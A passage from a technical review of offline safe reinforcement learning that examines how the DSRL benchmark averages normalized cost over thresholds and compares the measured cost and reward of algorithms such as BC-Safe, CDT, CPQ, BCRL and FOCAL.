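| Overreacts to a loose threshold | 4 | 30 | 148 | 0.93 | 2 of 3 |

Only the second algorithm has the versatility that the procedure is meant to measure, but the average doesn't separate it from the other two.

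### The same effect in the published results

BC-All provides a check for this effect because it copies every trajectory and never uses the threshold. Its cost should be the same at all three thresholds, apart from chance differences between test episodes, so multiplying its published score by their harmonic mean gives an estimate of its episodic cost.

In the Point robot's Goal level 1 task, BC-All has a published normalized cost of 0.95, which DSRL counts as safe. The implied episodic cost is 0.95 × 34.3, or about 33, which is well above the threshold of 20.

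BC-All counts as safe in seven of the 38 tasks under Liu and colleagues' scores, but in four of those seven its implied cost is above the tightest threshold. The table shows those four and, for comparison, one task in which BC-All narrowly fails.

| Task | Published score | Implied cost | Score at κ = 20 | Score at κ = 40 | Score at κ = 80 | DSRL label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal level 1 | 0.95 | 32.6 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.41 | Safe |
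| Point, Push level 2 | 0.91 | 31.2 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.39 | Safe |
| Car, Push level 2 | 0.90 | 30.9 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.39 | Safe |
| Point, Push level 1 | 0.61 | 20.9 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.26 | Safe |
| Point, Button level 1 | 1.05 | 36.0 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Unsafe |

The violation in the Push level 1 task is too small to be sure of, since the implied cost is an estimate. The other three violations are substantial. Similar results can also receive different labels. In both the Goal and Button tasks, BC-All appears to exceed the limit of 20 and meet the limits of 40 and 80, but it counts as safe in one and unsafe in the other.

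A separate measurement supports the estimate for the Goal task. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, trained BC-All once on the same dataset, ran it for 100 episodes and found an average cost of 36.9. This would score 1.08 on DSRL's three-threshold scale, just enough to change the label to unsafe. Haroon and Fleming used a single threshold of 25 for this task, so their score was 1.48.

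The two sets of results do not always agree this closely. In the Car robot's Goal level 1 task, the published score of 0.33 implies a cost of about 11, but Haroon and Fleming measured 22. Differences in training or evaluation can evidently change the cost a great deal, even for simple copying. Bai and colleagues also list 0.95 for BC-All in the Point robot's Goal task, but this is probably not a new measurement. They took some baseline results from earlier papers, and their BC-All scores for Safety-Gymnasium match those of Liu and colleagues.

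The problem doesn't show up in the published standard deviations either. Liu and colleagues describe them as covering all 180 episodes and give 0.07 for BC-All's normalized cost in the Point robot's Goal task. But a constant cost of 32.6 would produce scores of 1.63, 0.81 and 0.41 at the three thresholds, and the standard deviation of those scores alone is about 0.5. The published figure must measure something narrower, perhaps the variation between seeds after averaging over the thresholds.

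### Why tight thresholds count for more

One extra unit of cost adds 1/κ to the normalized cost, where κ is the cost threshold. This is 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 at thresholds of 10, 20 and 40. If a policy's cost is the same at all three, the threshold of 10 contributes four-sevenths of the total normalized cost, the threshold of 20 two-sevenths and the threshold of 40 one-seventh.

This weighting makes sense if the size of a violation relative to the limit matters more than its absolute size. Exceeding a limit by 5 gives a score of 1.5 when the limit is 10 and 1.125 when it is 40. But if each unit of cost is a collision, the five extra collisions may do the same damage in both cases, so the ratio is not a measure of harm.

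The extra weight also doesn't guarantee that a policy meets the tight limit, as the policy with a cost of 15 shows. One remedy would be to average only the excess above each threshold, so that unused allowance counts as zero. The same policy would then score 0.5, 0 and 0. Any average above zero would mean the policy had broken at least one limit.

A threshold of zero needs separate treatment because division by zero is undefined. The full formula in Liu and colleagues' paper is

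$$C_{\text{normalized}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon} .$$

Here ε is a small positive number if κ is 0, and zero otherwise. The 2023 version did not include the rule that ε is zero for other values of κ. With κ = 0, the formula becomes 1 + C_π/ε, so a policy with no cost scores 1 and any cost raises the score above 1. The choice of ε then doesn't affect whether a policy is labeled safe, but it does affect the score of any policy with a cost. An average cost of 0.5 gives a score of 6 if ε is 0.1 and 51 if ε is 0.01. An average of such a score and those for other thresholds would depend mainly on ε.

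None of DSRL's standard thresholds is zero, so the published results avoid this problem. A zero threshold would also require every test episode to have zero cost, because costs are never negative. At any higher threshold, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones in the average.

### What the average is good for

Liu and colleagues compare their procedure to average precision and the area under the curve, which summarise a classifier's performance across many cut-offs. The comparison supports using the average to rank algorithms when nobody knows which threshold a future user will need. It gives less support to labelling a policy safe because its average normalized cost is below 1. That average doesn't show that the policy meets any particular limit, just as the area under the curve doesn't show that a classifier performs adequately at any particular cut-off.

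The average also reduces the number of results to report. Seven algorithms on 38 tasks give 266 pairs of reward and cost, and reporting each threshold separately would give 798, which would be too many for a main table but manageable in an appendix or a data file.

Reporting results separately for each threshold would let users look up the threshold closest to their own requirement. It would also show whether an algorithm responds to the threshold at all, and whether a failing score comes from one threshold or all three. An algorithm with an average of 1.2 could slightly exceed every threshold, or it could comfortably meet two and fail badly at the third, in which case it might still be usable at the other two.

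The reward scores would also become easier to interpret. DSRL averages reward over all three thresholds, including any that the policy exceeded. If BC-All exceeds the limit of 20 in the Goal task, the return it earned there still counts towards its reward of 0.65, and the safe label wrongly suggests that BC-All earned that reward within the limits.

Averaging over tasks hides violations in the same way. Bai and colleagues report an average normalized cost of 0.95 for RCDT across 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but its score is above 1 in four of them, with a maximum of 2.46. Readers can see these four violations because the score for each task is listed above the average, but the scores for individual thresholds are not listed there.

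Some papers avoid averaging over thresholds. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its main results at a single threshold and separately considers the effect of raising it. Haroon and Fleming report unnormalized cost beside a stated limit for each task, so a reader can compare BC-All's cost of 36.9 with any other limit. For an algorithm that adapts to the threshold, the table would need a separate cost for each threshold.

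## How cost and return trade off in the measured results

Liu and colleagues trained seven algorithms on the 38 datasets. BC-Safe, which copies only the trajectories within the cost limit, was the only algorithm whose average normalized cost stayed below 1 in all three simulators, but it earned less reward than most of the others. The table gives the average normalized reward and cost in each simulator.

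| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym reward | Bullet-Safety-Gym cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 | 3.29 | 0.74 | 3.11 | 0.54 | 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 | 2.70 | 0.48 | 3.80 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
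| CPQ | 0.27 | 2.79 | 0.33 | 1.12 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 | 2.65 | 0.55 | 2.55 | 0.58 | 2.77 |

BC-Safe uses the same training formula as BC-All but leaves out the unsafe trajectories, so comparing the two shows the effect of removing them. BC-Safe's cost was about three-quarters lower in each simulator. Its reward was 0.12 lower in the two robot simulators and 0.24 lower in MetaDrive, where BC-All's reward was only 0.42.

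CDT, which takes the cost limit as an input, earned higher returns than BC-Safe in all three simulators, but its average cost was slightly above the limit in two of them. BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE had average costs of two to three times the limit in all three.

### Counting the tasks within the limit

A single bad result can dominate these averages. BC-Safe had a cost of 3.25 in the MetaDrive task with hard roads and sparse traffic, but averaged only 0.24 over the other eight driving tasks. The next table shows the number of tasks in which each algorithm had a normalized cost of at most 1. These scores are still averages over three thresholds, so some policies exceeded the tightest one.

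| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium (21) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | All tasks (38) | Within the limit, reward at least 0.5 | Highest cost in any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 13.10 |
| BC-Safe | 17 | 6 | 8 | 31 | 7 | 3.38 |
| CDT | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 11 | 2.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 18.21 |
| BEAR-Lag | 4 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 7.78 |
| CPQ | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 3 | 12.51 |
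| COptiDICE | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 8.61 |

CPQ was safe in 20 tasks and CDT in 21, but in 14 of CPQ's 20 the reward was below 0.1, so the policy achieved almost nothing. BEAR-Lag was safe in 14 tasks, and its highest reward in them was also low, at 0.22. CDT leads by a wide margin in the number of safe tasks that meet the reward cut-off of 0.5, although this cut-off is arbitrary because the best safe reward differs between tasks.

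Liu and colleagues say that CDT outperforms BC-Safe in most tasks, but this depends on how one ranks the policies. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* ranks policies by safety before reward, and ranks two unsafe policies by lower cost. Under that rule, CDT wins 20 of the 38 tasks, BC-Safe wins 17, and they tie in one. In Safety-Gymnasium, BC-Safe wins 12 and CDT wins 8.

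CDT's violations were moderate compared with those of the other algorithms. It exceeded the cost limit in 17 tasks, including all eight Goal and Button tasks, but its cost was never more than about 2.5 times the limit.

### Swings within a single algorithm

The results of CPQ and BCQ-Lag on one task were a poor guide to their results on another. CPQ had a cost of 12.5 in the Car robot's Button level 2 task but almost no cost in any driving task, where its reward was slightly negative. BCQ-Lag had a cost of 18.2 with HalfCheetah but 0.17 with Walker2d, another simulated runner with the same kind of speed limit.

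The highest of these scores imply more cost than any trajectory in the data. Liu and colleagues list a maximum recorded cost of 250 for the HalfCheetah. A policy with a cost of 250 at all three thresholds would score

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{250}{20}+\frac{250}{40}+\frac{250}{80}\right)\approx 7.3 ,$$

so a score of 18.2 means that BCQ-Lag's average cost was well above 250 at one threshold or more. CPQ's score in the Button task also implies a cost above the listed maximum, which is 300 there.

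Haroon and Fleming also found that CPQ had a high cost in that task. When they trained it on the same data with a limit of 25, its average cost was 460, meaning that the robot violated a constraint during nearly half of each episode.

Other results changed more between studies. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which shares several authors with the DSRL paper, tested CPQ on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a single threshold of 10. CPQ's normalized cost was 0.00 for the circling car and 9.67 for the circling drone, so averaging over thresholds does not explain the large differences between tasks. In the later DSRL results, the circling drone's cost was 1.28, but its reward fell to −0.22. The data and the thresholds both differed, so it is unclear which made the policy more conservative.

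### Biased cost estimates as an explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute the swings to biased cost estimates, which make a policy unsafe if they are too low and too conservative if they are too high. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* gave the same explanation earlier. By contrast, *Don't Trade Off Safety* says that errors in a reward critic are harmless as long as it ranks the actions correctly.

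The clearest direct evidence comes from online learning. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined SAC-Lag, an algorithm that penalises predicted cost and learns partly from old episodes. SAC-Lag severely underestimated cost and did poorly at meeting its constraints. The underestimate begins when the algorithm searches for low-cost actions, and grows because each prediction becomes part of the training target for earlier steps.

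A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the search lowers every training target by 0.02 and the discount factor is 0.99. The errors add up to

$$0.02\times(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots)=\frac{0.02}{1-0.99}=2 .$$

This is as large as the discounted limit for a threshold of 20 over 1,000 steps, so a bias of 0.02 per step could hide a serious violation.

Some of DSRL's results fit this account. In all four Button tasks, CPQ had both the highest reward and the highest cost of the seven algorithms. CPQ doesn't count the reward of an action whose predicted cost is over the limit, so its critic very likely predicted costs within the limit for many actions that were in fact costly.

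BCQ-Lag is a less clear case. It had a higher cost than BC-All in 25 of the 38 tasks, even though it penalises predicted cost and BC-All ignores cost. Its cost of 18.2 with the HalfCheetah is less surprising given BC-All's 13.1. BCQ-Lag's critic may have underestimated cost, which would make the penalty too weak. But BCQ-Lag also has to choose actions that resemble the recorded ones, and if most of those are risky, it may have few safe actions to choose from even with an accurate critic.

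BEAR-Lag differs from BCQ-Lag mainly in how it stays close to the data, yet in MetaDrive BCQ-Lag drove recklessly and BEAR-Lag barely drove. If biased critics caused both results, the bias must depend heavily on the rest of the algorithm.

The safety-related settings may also have contributed, because Liu and colleagues tuned them at a threshold of 40 and then tested the algorithms at thresholds from 10 to 80. A penalty that works at 40 could be too weak at 10. Converting the episodic threshold poorly into a discounted limit could also produce unsafe policies, even with perfect predictions.

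Liu and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested on DSRL, because they do not report a direct comparison between each critic's prediction and the cost that the same policy incurs in the simulator. The pattern itself is well supported. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also found that its baselines, including BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE, often exceeded the limit or earned low returns across the 38 tasks.

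### The Circle tasks in two simulators

Liu and colleagues report that many algorithms fail on the Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium but stay safe on the Bullet-Safety-Gym versions, which they call almost identical.

Algorithms met the cost limit on Circle tasks more often in Bullet-Safety-Gym than in Safety-Gymnasium, but most results exceeded the limit in both. Each simulator has four Circle tasks, and of the 28 results from seven algorithms, nine were within the limit in Bullet-Safety-Gym and four in Safety-Gymnasium. BC-Safe met the limit on four tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym and two in Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ on three and one, and CDT on two and one. BC-All, BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE exceeded it on every Circle task in both simulators, although their average costs were lower in Bullet-Safety-Gym.

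Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's usually longer episodes and shorter simulated time per action, which require a policy to make more decisions. The results for the Ant are consistent with this explanation. Its Bullet-Safety-Gym episodes last 500 steps, like those in Safety-Gymnasium, and it had the highest cost of the Bullet-Safety-Gym Circle tasks for five of the seven algorithms. But the Ant also has eight joints to control, so episode length may not be the reason.

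The thresholds don't seem to be the reason either. The lowest threshold allows a violation on 4% of steps in Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks and 2% to 5% in Bullet-Safety-Gym's.

BC-Safe's average cost in the Circle tasks was 1.48 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.76 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Biased cost predictions can't explain the higher cost in Safety-Gymnasium, because BC-Safe has no cost critic. Errors in copying the dataset's actions can, because they have more time to accumulate in longer episodes. The same errors would affect the other algorithms too, however good their critics are.

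### A second comparison on 15 tasks

In 2026, Haroon and Fleming retrained several of the algorithms on 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used one cost limit per task, 20 for the Velocity tasks and 25 for the others. The table shows the number of tasks on which each algorithm stayed within the limit. The last column gives the number for the same tasks in Liu and colleagues' results.

| Algorithm | Velocity (5) | Goal (4) | Button (4) | Circle (2) | All 15 | Liu and colleagues |
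|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| BC-Safe | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| CDT | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| CPQ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| COptiDICE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two studies trained and tested the algorithms separately but rank them in nearly the same order. Their results differ more on the size of the violations. In the Point robot's Button level 1 task, CDT had a normalized cost of 1.68 in Liu and colleagues' results and 4.66 in Haroon and Fleming's. Haroon and Fleming's tighter cost limit accounts for only part of the difference.

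BC-Safe stayed within the cost limit in 12 tasks, but in some of them its return was much lower than that of other methods. In the same Button task, its average return was 1.6, compared with 7.5 for copying everything and 23.1 for CDT, which incurred more than four times the permitted cost. CDT also had a higher return than BC-Safe in all five tasks where CDT stayed within the limit. With the Hopper, a one-legged robot, CDT's return was 1,457 and BC-Safe's was 365. Most of CPQ's safe results again had very low returns, including 4 for the Swimmer and −3,000 for the Ant.

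BC-Safe exceeded the cost limit in three tasks, even though it copied only trajectories within the limit. Its average cost was 37 for the Swimmer, against a limit of 20. It was 33 in the Point robot's Button level 2 task and 44 in its Circle level 2 task, both with a limit of 25. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the data caused the Button and Circle failures, because they contain no subset that is safe to copy.

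Their own results cast doubt on this for the Circle task, where CDT, trained on the full dataset and given a target cost of 15 or less, kept its average cost within the limit. The data therefore contain enough information to learn a safe policy, and BC-Safe fails because it copies only the safe trajectories. In the Button task, CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE did even worse than BC-Safe.

### Asking CDT for a lower cost

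If CDT violates the cost limit, a user can set its target cost below the limit. Haroon and Fleming tried targets as low as 5, a fifth of the limit in the Goal, Button and Circle tasks. The table gives the resulting average cost in six of the tasks.

| Task | Limit | Cost at target 5 | Cost at target 10 | Cost at target 15 | Cost at target equal to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, Velocity | 20 | 6.9 | 11.4 | – | 21.5 |
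| Point, Circle level 2 | 25 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 32.2 |
| Point, Goal level 1 | 25 | 30.3 | 34.1 | 36.4 | 35.7 |
| Car, Goal level 1 | 25 | 40.9 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| Point, Button level 1 | 25 | 100.4 | 101.0 | 104.4 | 101.2 |
| Car, Button level 2 | 25 | 114.9 | 103.8 | 100.2 | 112.9 |

Lowering CDT's cost target reduced the cost considerably for the Swimmer and in the Circle task, and barely affected the return. With a target of 5, CDT would have stayed within the limit in seven of the 15 tasks. In the eight Goal and Button tasks, changing the target made little difference, and CDT exceeded the limit at every target.

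Chance is a likely reason, because a low recorded cost in these tasks often reflects a lucky layout. The data therefore gives the network little basis for associating a low target with different actions. Liu and colleagues also identify highly random tasks as CDT's weakness.

Haroon and Fleming found that changing the training data lowered CDT's cost more than changing its target cost did. They retrained CDT on small sets of mostly safe trajectories chosen with their own filtering method. In the level 1 Goal tasks, its average cost fell from about 37 to 5 for the Point robot and 7 for the Car, but its return fell by more than 70% for both, to below BC-Safe's. When the training data included unsafe trajectories with high returns, CDT evidently imitated them regardless of its target cost.

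### What happens when the costs are exact

Haroon and Fleming also tested whether accurate cost values would be enough to make a policy safe. They used a form of weighted copying called advantage-weighted regression, which trains the policy with

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

The advantage A scores how much the recorded action improved safety, and β controls how much more weight higher scores receive. The standard version caps each weight at 20. This weighting resembles the last stage of COptiDICE, which also copies individual steps with different weights.

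The advantage was computed from three different values: the exact cost of each state, the exact discounted cost that followed it in the recording, and a safety score from a neural network trained only on comparisons of which of two short clips was safer. The table compares the resulting average costs in nine tasks with those of BC-All and BC-Safe.

| Task | Limit | BC-All | Weighted by exact current cost | Weighted by exact future cost | Weighted by learned score | BC-Safe |
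|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Velocity | 20 | 106 | 235 | 297 | 0 | 3 |
| Walker2d, Velocity | 20 | 10 | 24 | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| Ant, Velocity | 20 | 175 | 169 | 251 | 0 | 6 |
| Hopper, Velocity | 20 | 131 | 85 | 64 | 18 | 18 |
| Swimmer, Velocity | 20 | 92 | 19 | 56 | 1 | 37 |
| Car, Goal level 1 | 25 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| Car, Goal level 2 | 25 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 29 | 16 |
| Point, Goal level 1 | 25 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 22 | 13 |
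| Point, Goal level 2 | 25 | 77 | 84 | 74 | 50 | 21 |
| **Tasks within the limit** | | **2** | **2** | **1** | **7** | **8** |

Weighting by exact costs was no safer overall than copying everything (BC-All). Weighting by the learned score was safer in every task, apparently because the score also falls in states near a violation, so it can discourage the actions that lead there. The exact current cost is zero until the violation happens. However, some of the learned score's safety came from the agent hardly moving. Its return for the Swimmer was 15, compared with 120 for BC-All.

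Haroon and Fleming conclude that the weighting itself is at fault. Avoiding a hazard takes a series of coordinated actions, and weighting each step separately breaks up the series. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary corridor in which every step offers a safe action with no cost and a risky one with a cost of 1. The state records only the position in the corridor. If a share p of the recorded actions at each position is safe, and safe actions get W times the weight of risky ones, the policy chooses the safe action with probability

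$$p'=\frac{pW}{pW+1-p} .$$

In the simulation, a fifth of the trajectories are entirely safe, and 70% of the actions in the rest are safe, so the overall probability of a safe action, p, is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. The table gives the probability that the policy gets through the corridor without any cost.

| Training | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting (W = 1) | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
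| W = 20 | 86% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| W = 400 | 99% | 92% | 45% |
| Copying only the cost-free trajectories | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The weights needed for a cost-free run increase with the corridor's length. Selecting whole trajectories avoids the problem because the selected data contain no risky actions.

The corridor makes step-by-step weighting look worse than it would under DSRL's rules, because the corridor allows no cost. With W = 20, about 1.6% of the policy's steps are risky, and its average cost over 1,000 steps is 15.5, which would satisfy a threshold of 20. Real states also contain some information about earlier actions, such as the robot's speed, which helps a policy continue a manoeuvre it has begun.

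Further experiments support the conclusion, with exceptions. Haroon and Fleming trained a version of BC-Safe on short safe clips instead of whole safe trajectories, and it stayed within the limit in only two of the 15 tasks. Safe clips are not always good examples, because a clip can end just before the robot drives into a hazard. In the Point robot's Goal level 1 task, however, sharper weights based on the learned score reduced the cost to 16, but also reduced the return by about a third.

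The most informative exception is a model, trained on the full cost labels, that predicts the future cost of individual actions. Using it to score alternative actions kept cost within the limit in five of the nine tasks, four of them Velocity tasks. The Ant's cost was 5, and its return was as high as BC-All's. The exact values therefore failed in those tasks at least partly because of the kind of value used. The same model failed in three of the four Goal tasks, where its cost was between 32 and 50.

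### How far the two explanations go

Both explanations attribute the failures to how the cost of a single step relates to the total cost of an episode. Both also fit BC-Safe's good results, since BC-Safe neither predicts cost nor weights steps separately. They imply different remedies, because a more accurate cost critic would make the policies safer if Liu and colleagues are right, but an algorithm that weights individual steps could still fail with perfect cost values if Haroon and Fleming are right.

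Haroon and Fleming's test does not refute the cost-estimation explanation. Their exact values are the future costs recorded under the old behaviour policy, but the cost critics in BCQ-Lag and CPQ must estimate future costs under the new policy, which recorded data cannot show. These algorithms also search for better actions instead of reweighting the recorded ones, so the test is more relevant to COptiDICE.

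Biased estimates can explain both reckless and timid policies. Separate weighting mainly explains reckless ones and offers no obvious reason for CPQ's near-zero cost and reward in MetaDrive, a simulator that Haroon and Fleming did not test. Neither explanation fits CDT's violations in the Goal and Button tasks, because CDT has no cost critic and uses reward and cost totals for the rest of the episode. Those violations seem to have a separate cause, such as randomness in the recorded costs.

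One could distinguish between the explanations by running a policy trained with CPQ or BCQ-Lag many times from the same states, measuring the cost that follows each action, and continuing training with those measurements in place of the critic's estimates. If the policy then met the limit, the critic was the main problem. Neither study reports this experiment, which requires a simulator rather than a fixed log.

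## What later methods achieve, and at which thresholds

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, BC-Safe kept its average cost within the limit in 31 of the 38 tasks, more than any other algorithm. Two papers from 2026 report higher counts. Brahmanage and Kumar's method stayed within the limit in all 38 tasks under DSRL's three thresholds. The method in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so in 36 tasks under a single, much stricter limit of 10. These two counts don't show which method is safer, because they come from different tests.

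### One policy for many thresholds

Retraining for every cost limit is inconvenient when the limit varies between users or trips, so several later methods train once and take the limit as an input, as CDT does. CAPS (constraint-adaptive policy switching) trains several policies and switches between them according to the remaining cost budget. CCAC (constraint-conditioned actor-critic) gives the limit to both the policy and its critics. When Brahmanage and Kumar ran the two methods under DSRL's thresholds, CAPS stayed within the limit in 34 tasks and CCAC in 22. CCAC's 22 tasks include all nine driving tasks, but its average return on those was lower than that of the worst recorded drive.

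Bai and colleagues designed RCDT after working out what a network like CDT would learn from unlimited data. Let F(s) be the return and cost that the user requests in state s, and let π_β be the behaviour policy. The network would learn the policy

$$\pi_F(a\mid s)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(F(s)\mid s,a)}{P(F(s)\mid s)} .$$

The fraction gives more weight to actions that the requested totals often followed. Suppose drivers in some state braked half the time and overtook the other half, and the requested totals followed 1% of the braking and 3% of the overtaking. The policy would then overtake three times out of four, even though 97% of the recorded overtaking led to different totals.

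Bai and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap between the requested and achieved totals. The bound grows with the square of the episode length and with 1/α, where α is the smallest probability, over starting states, that a recorded trajectory matches the request. Requesting a high return at a low cost is therefore unreliable if few recorded trajectories achieved both.

RCDT changes CDT's training in three ways. It adds a penalty on estimated cost, whose weight adjusts automatically like the multiplier λ in a Lagrangian method. It gives more weight to trajectories with a good balance of return and cost, and it uses a reward critic to favour actions with high predicted return. The penalty makes RCDT partly dependent on cost estimates, which CDT avoided. Even with the penalty, RCDT exceeded the cost limit in four of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

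### Tracking the budget when outcomes are random

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL (budget-conditioned reachability), first ignores reward and learns the lowest discounted cost that any policy could achieve. Call this V(s) from state s, and Q(s, a) if the policy must start with action a. If the remaining budget is δ, the method permits an action only when Q(s, a) ≤ δ. After a step to state s′, the new budget is

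$$\delta'=V(s')+\frac{\delta-Q(s,a)}{\gamma} .$$

An invented example without discounting (γ = 1) shows why the update includes V(s′). The budget is 7, and an action with no immediate cost leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest achievable cost is 2 or to one where it is 10. Q is therefore 6, so the method permits the action. Subtracting only the cost so far would leave a budget of 7 in both states, and in the worse state every action would exceed it. BCRL's update instead adds the spare unit (7 − 6 = 1) to each state's minimum, which gives budgets of 3 and 11. These average 7, so the constraint holds on average, but an unlucky episode can cost 11.

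During training, BCRL pairs each recorded step with a random budget large enough to allow the recorded action. BCRL can therefore use every step in the dataset, including those from trajectories that BC-Safe would discard. It then learns to maximise reward with the budget as an extra input.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this update satisfies the constraint if the values of V and Q are exact. The proof doesn't directly cover the policies they tested, because in the benchmark tests the program sets the budget by a different rule. It subtracts the cost so far from κ, divides the rest by the number of remaining steps and converts the result into a discounted budget. With κ = 20, 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the budget starts at about 2.0. If the policy has incurred a cost of 5 by step 500, the budget rises to about 3.0.

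The result of 38 out of 38 also depends on the settings and the quality of the cost critic. One setting, the reward expectile, controls how optimistically the method estimates future reward. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the running ball's normalized cost from 0.07 to 3.30. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training the cost critic after 80% of the usual steps, the normalized cost in the Car robot's two Circle tasks was 1.72 and 1.03, compared with about 0.5 after full training. They describe the overall effect of a weaker critic as minor, which fits their results for the Goal tasks better than those for the Circle tasks.

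### Staying where violations are avoidable

FISOR, a method from 2024, aims for no violations at all instead of an acceptable total. It calls a state feasible if some policy could avoid every future violation from there. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which proposes a successor called FOCAL, defines feasibility with

$$V_h(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t) .$$

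Here h is −1 in a state without cost and 25 in a state with cost. In a deterministic example, a car that can still brake before a barrier has a value of −1, and a car that can no longer avoid hitting it has a value of 25.

Both methods train the policy to maximise reward while staying feasible in feasible states, and to reduce violations in all other states. Unlike CPQ, they therefore still have an objective when every action looks unsafe. But because h is 25 for any cost, large or small, it can't be used to favour a minor collision over a severe one.

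FISOR trains its policy by advantage-weighted copying, similar to the method that Haroon and Fleming tested, so errors in the estimated advantage affect the weights exponentially. If A/β is too high by 2, the weight is about 7.4 times too large. FOCAL instead generates actions close to the recorded ones and adjusts them with one of two critics. In feasible states it uses the reward critic to raise predicted reward, and elsewhere it uses the hazard critic to reduce predicted violations. When choosing an action, it generates 16 candidates, rejects those that the hazard critic predicts are unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. A version of FOCAL with weighted copying exceeded the cost limit at several points during training in the two tasks that the paper examines.

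FOCAL and FISOR both stayed within the limits in all 26 tasks in the FOCAL paper. FOCAL earned more reward in 16 tasks, less in nine and the same in one. However, in the three tasks with violations to analyse, FOCAL's hazard critic had approved the action at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded or coincided with a violation. Those actions didn't necessarily cause the violations, since the policy may have made its mistake later.

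In a test that resembles learning from a careful operator's log, the same paper trains FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost in three Velocity datasets. These subsets still contained violations, with average episodic costs between 10 and 19. Trajectories without violations made up less than 3% of each full dataset, too few to train on. The policies incurred no cost in testing, but the Hopper's reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 and the Ant's from 0.81 to 0.46, while the HalfCheetah's hardly changed.

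Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, address the loss of reward that often comes with such strict safety. They add a target return z to the state x and learn

$$\hat V(x,z)=\sup_{\pi}\min\left\{\text{return}-z,\ \text{lowest future safety margin}\right\} .$$

The return is discounted, and the safety margin is negative in a forbidden state. The value is at least zero only if some policy can earn the target z without entering a forbidden state. If the best safe policy earns 70 and a risky one earns 100, the value is at least zero for targets up to 70. EpiFlow searches for this highest target and then chooses actions that support it.

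With limited data, a network can learn to ignore z and predict safety alone. Tayal and colleagues prevent this by penalising any value above the best achievable return minus z. They report near-zero violations in boat navigation, Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym. Their theory assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so it doesn't cover tasks with random traffic.

### Sorting trajectories or restricting actions

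TraC, the method of *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, sorts trajectories into desirable and undesirable sets by their total reward and cost, then trains the policy to imitate the first set and avoid the second. BC-Safe, by contrast, does not train on the trajectories it rejects. Both methods classify whole trajectories, so in tasks with random layouts they can select a trajectory for imitation because its layout was favorable rather than because its actions were good.

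LSPC, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, restricts individual actions. It first trains a variational autoencoder to imitate the most cautious policy that the data support, then trains a second policy to choose codes that the autoencoder turns into high-reward actions. Because the second policy acts only through the autoencoder, its actions should stay close to safe ones. In Brahmanage and Kumar's tests, LSPC was within the limit in 20 or 37 tasks, depending on how long they trained it and which version of the policy they scored.

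### Planning a stretch of behaviour at once

Chen and colleagues' method, SDGD (safe decoupled guidance diffusion), plans ahead before acting. Its diffusion model generates a stretch of future states and actions, the program carries out the first few steps, and then it plans again. For a cost limit l, SDGD aims to generate trajectories with the probability

$$p^*(\tau\mid l)\ \propto\ p_\beta(\tau)\;\mathbb{1}[C(\tau)\le l]\;e^{\lambda R(\tau)} .$$

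The first factor favours trajectories like those in the data, the second excludes any that exceed the limit, and the third favours high return, with λ setting how strongly.

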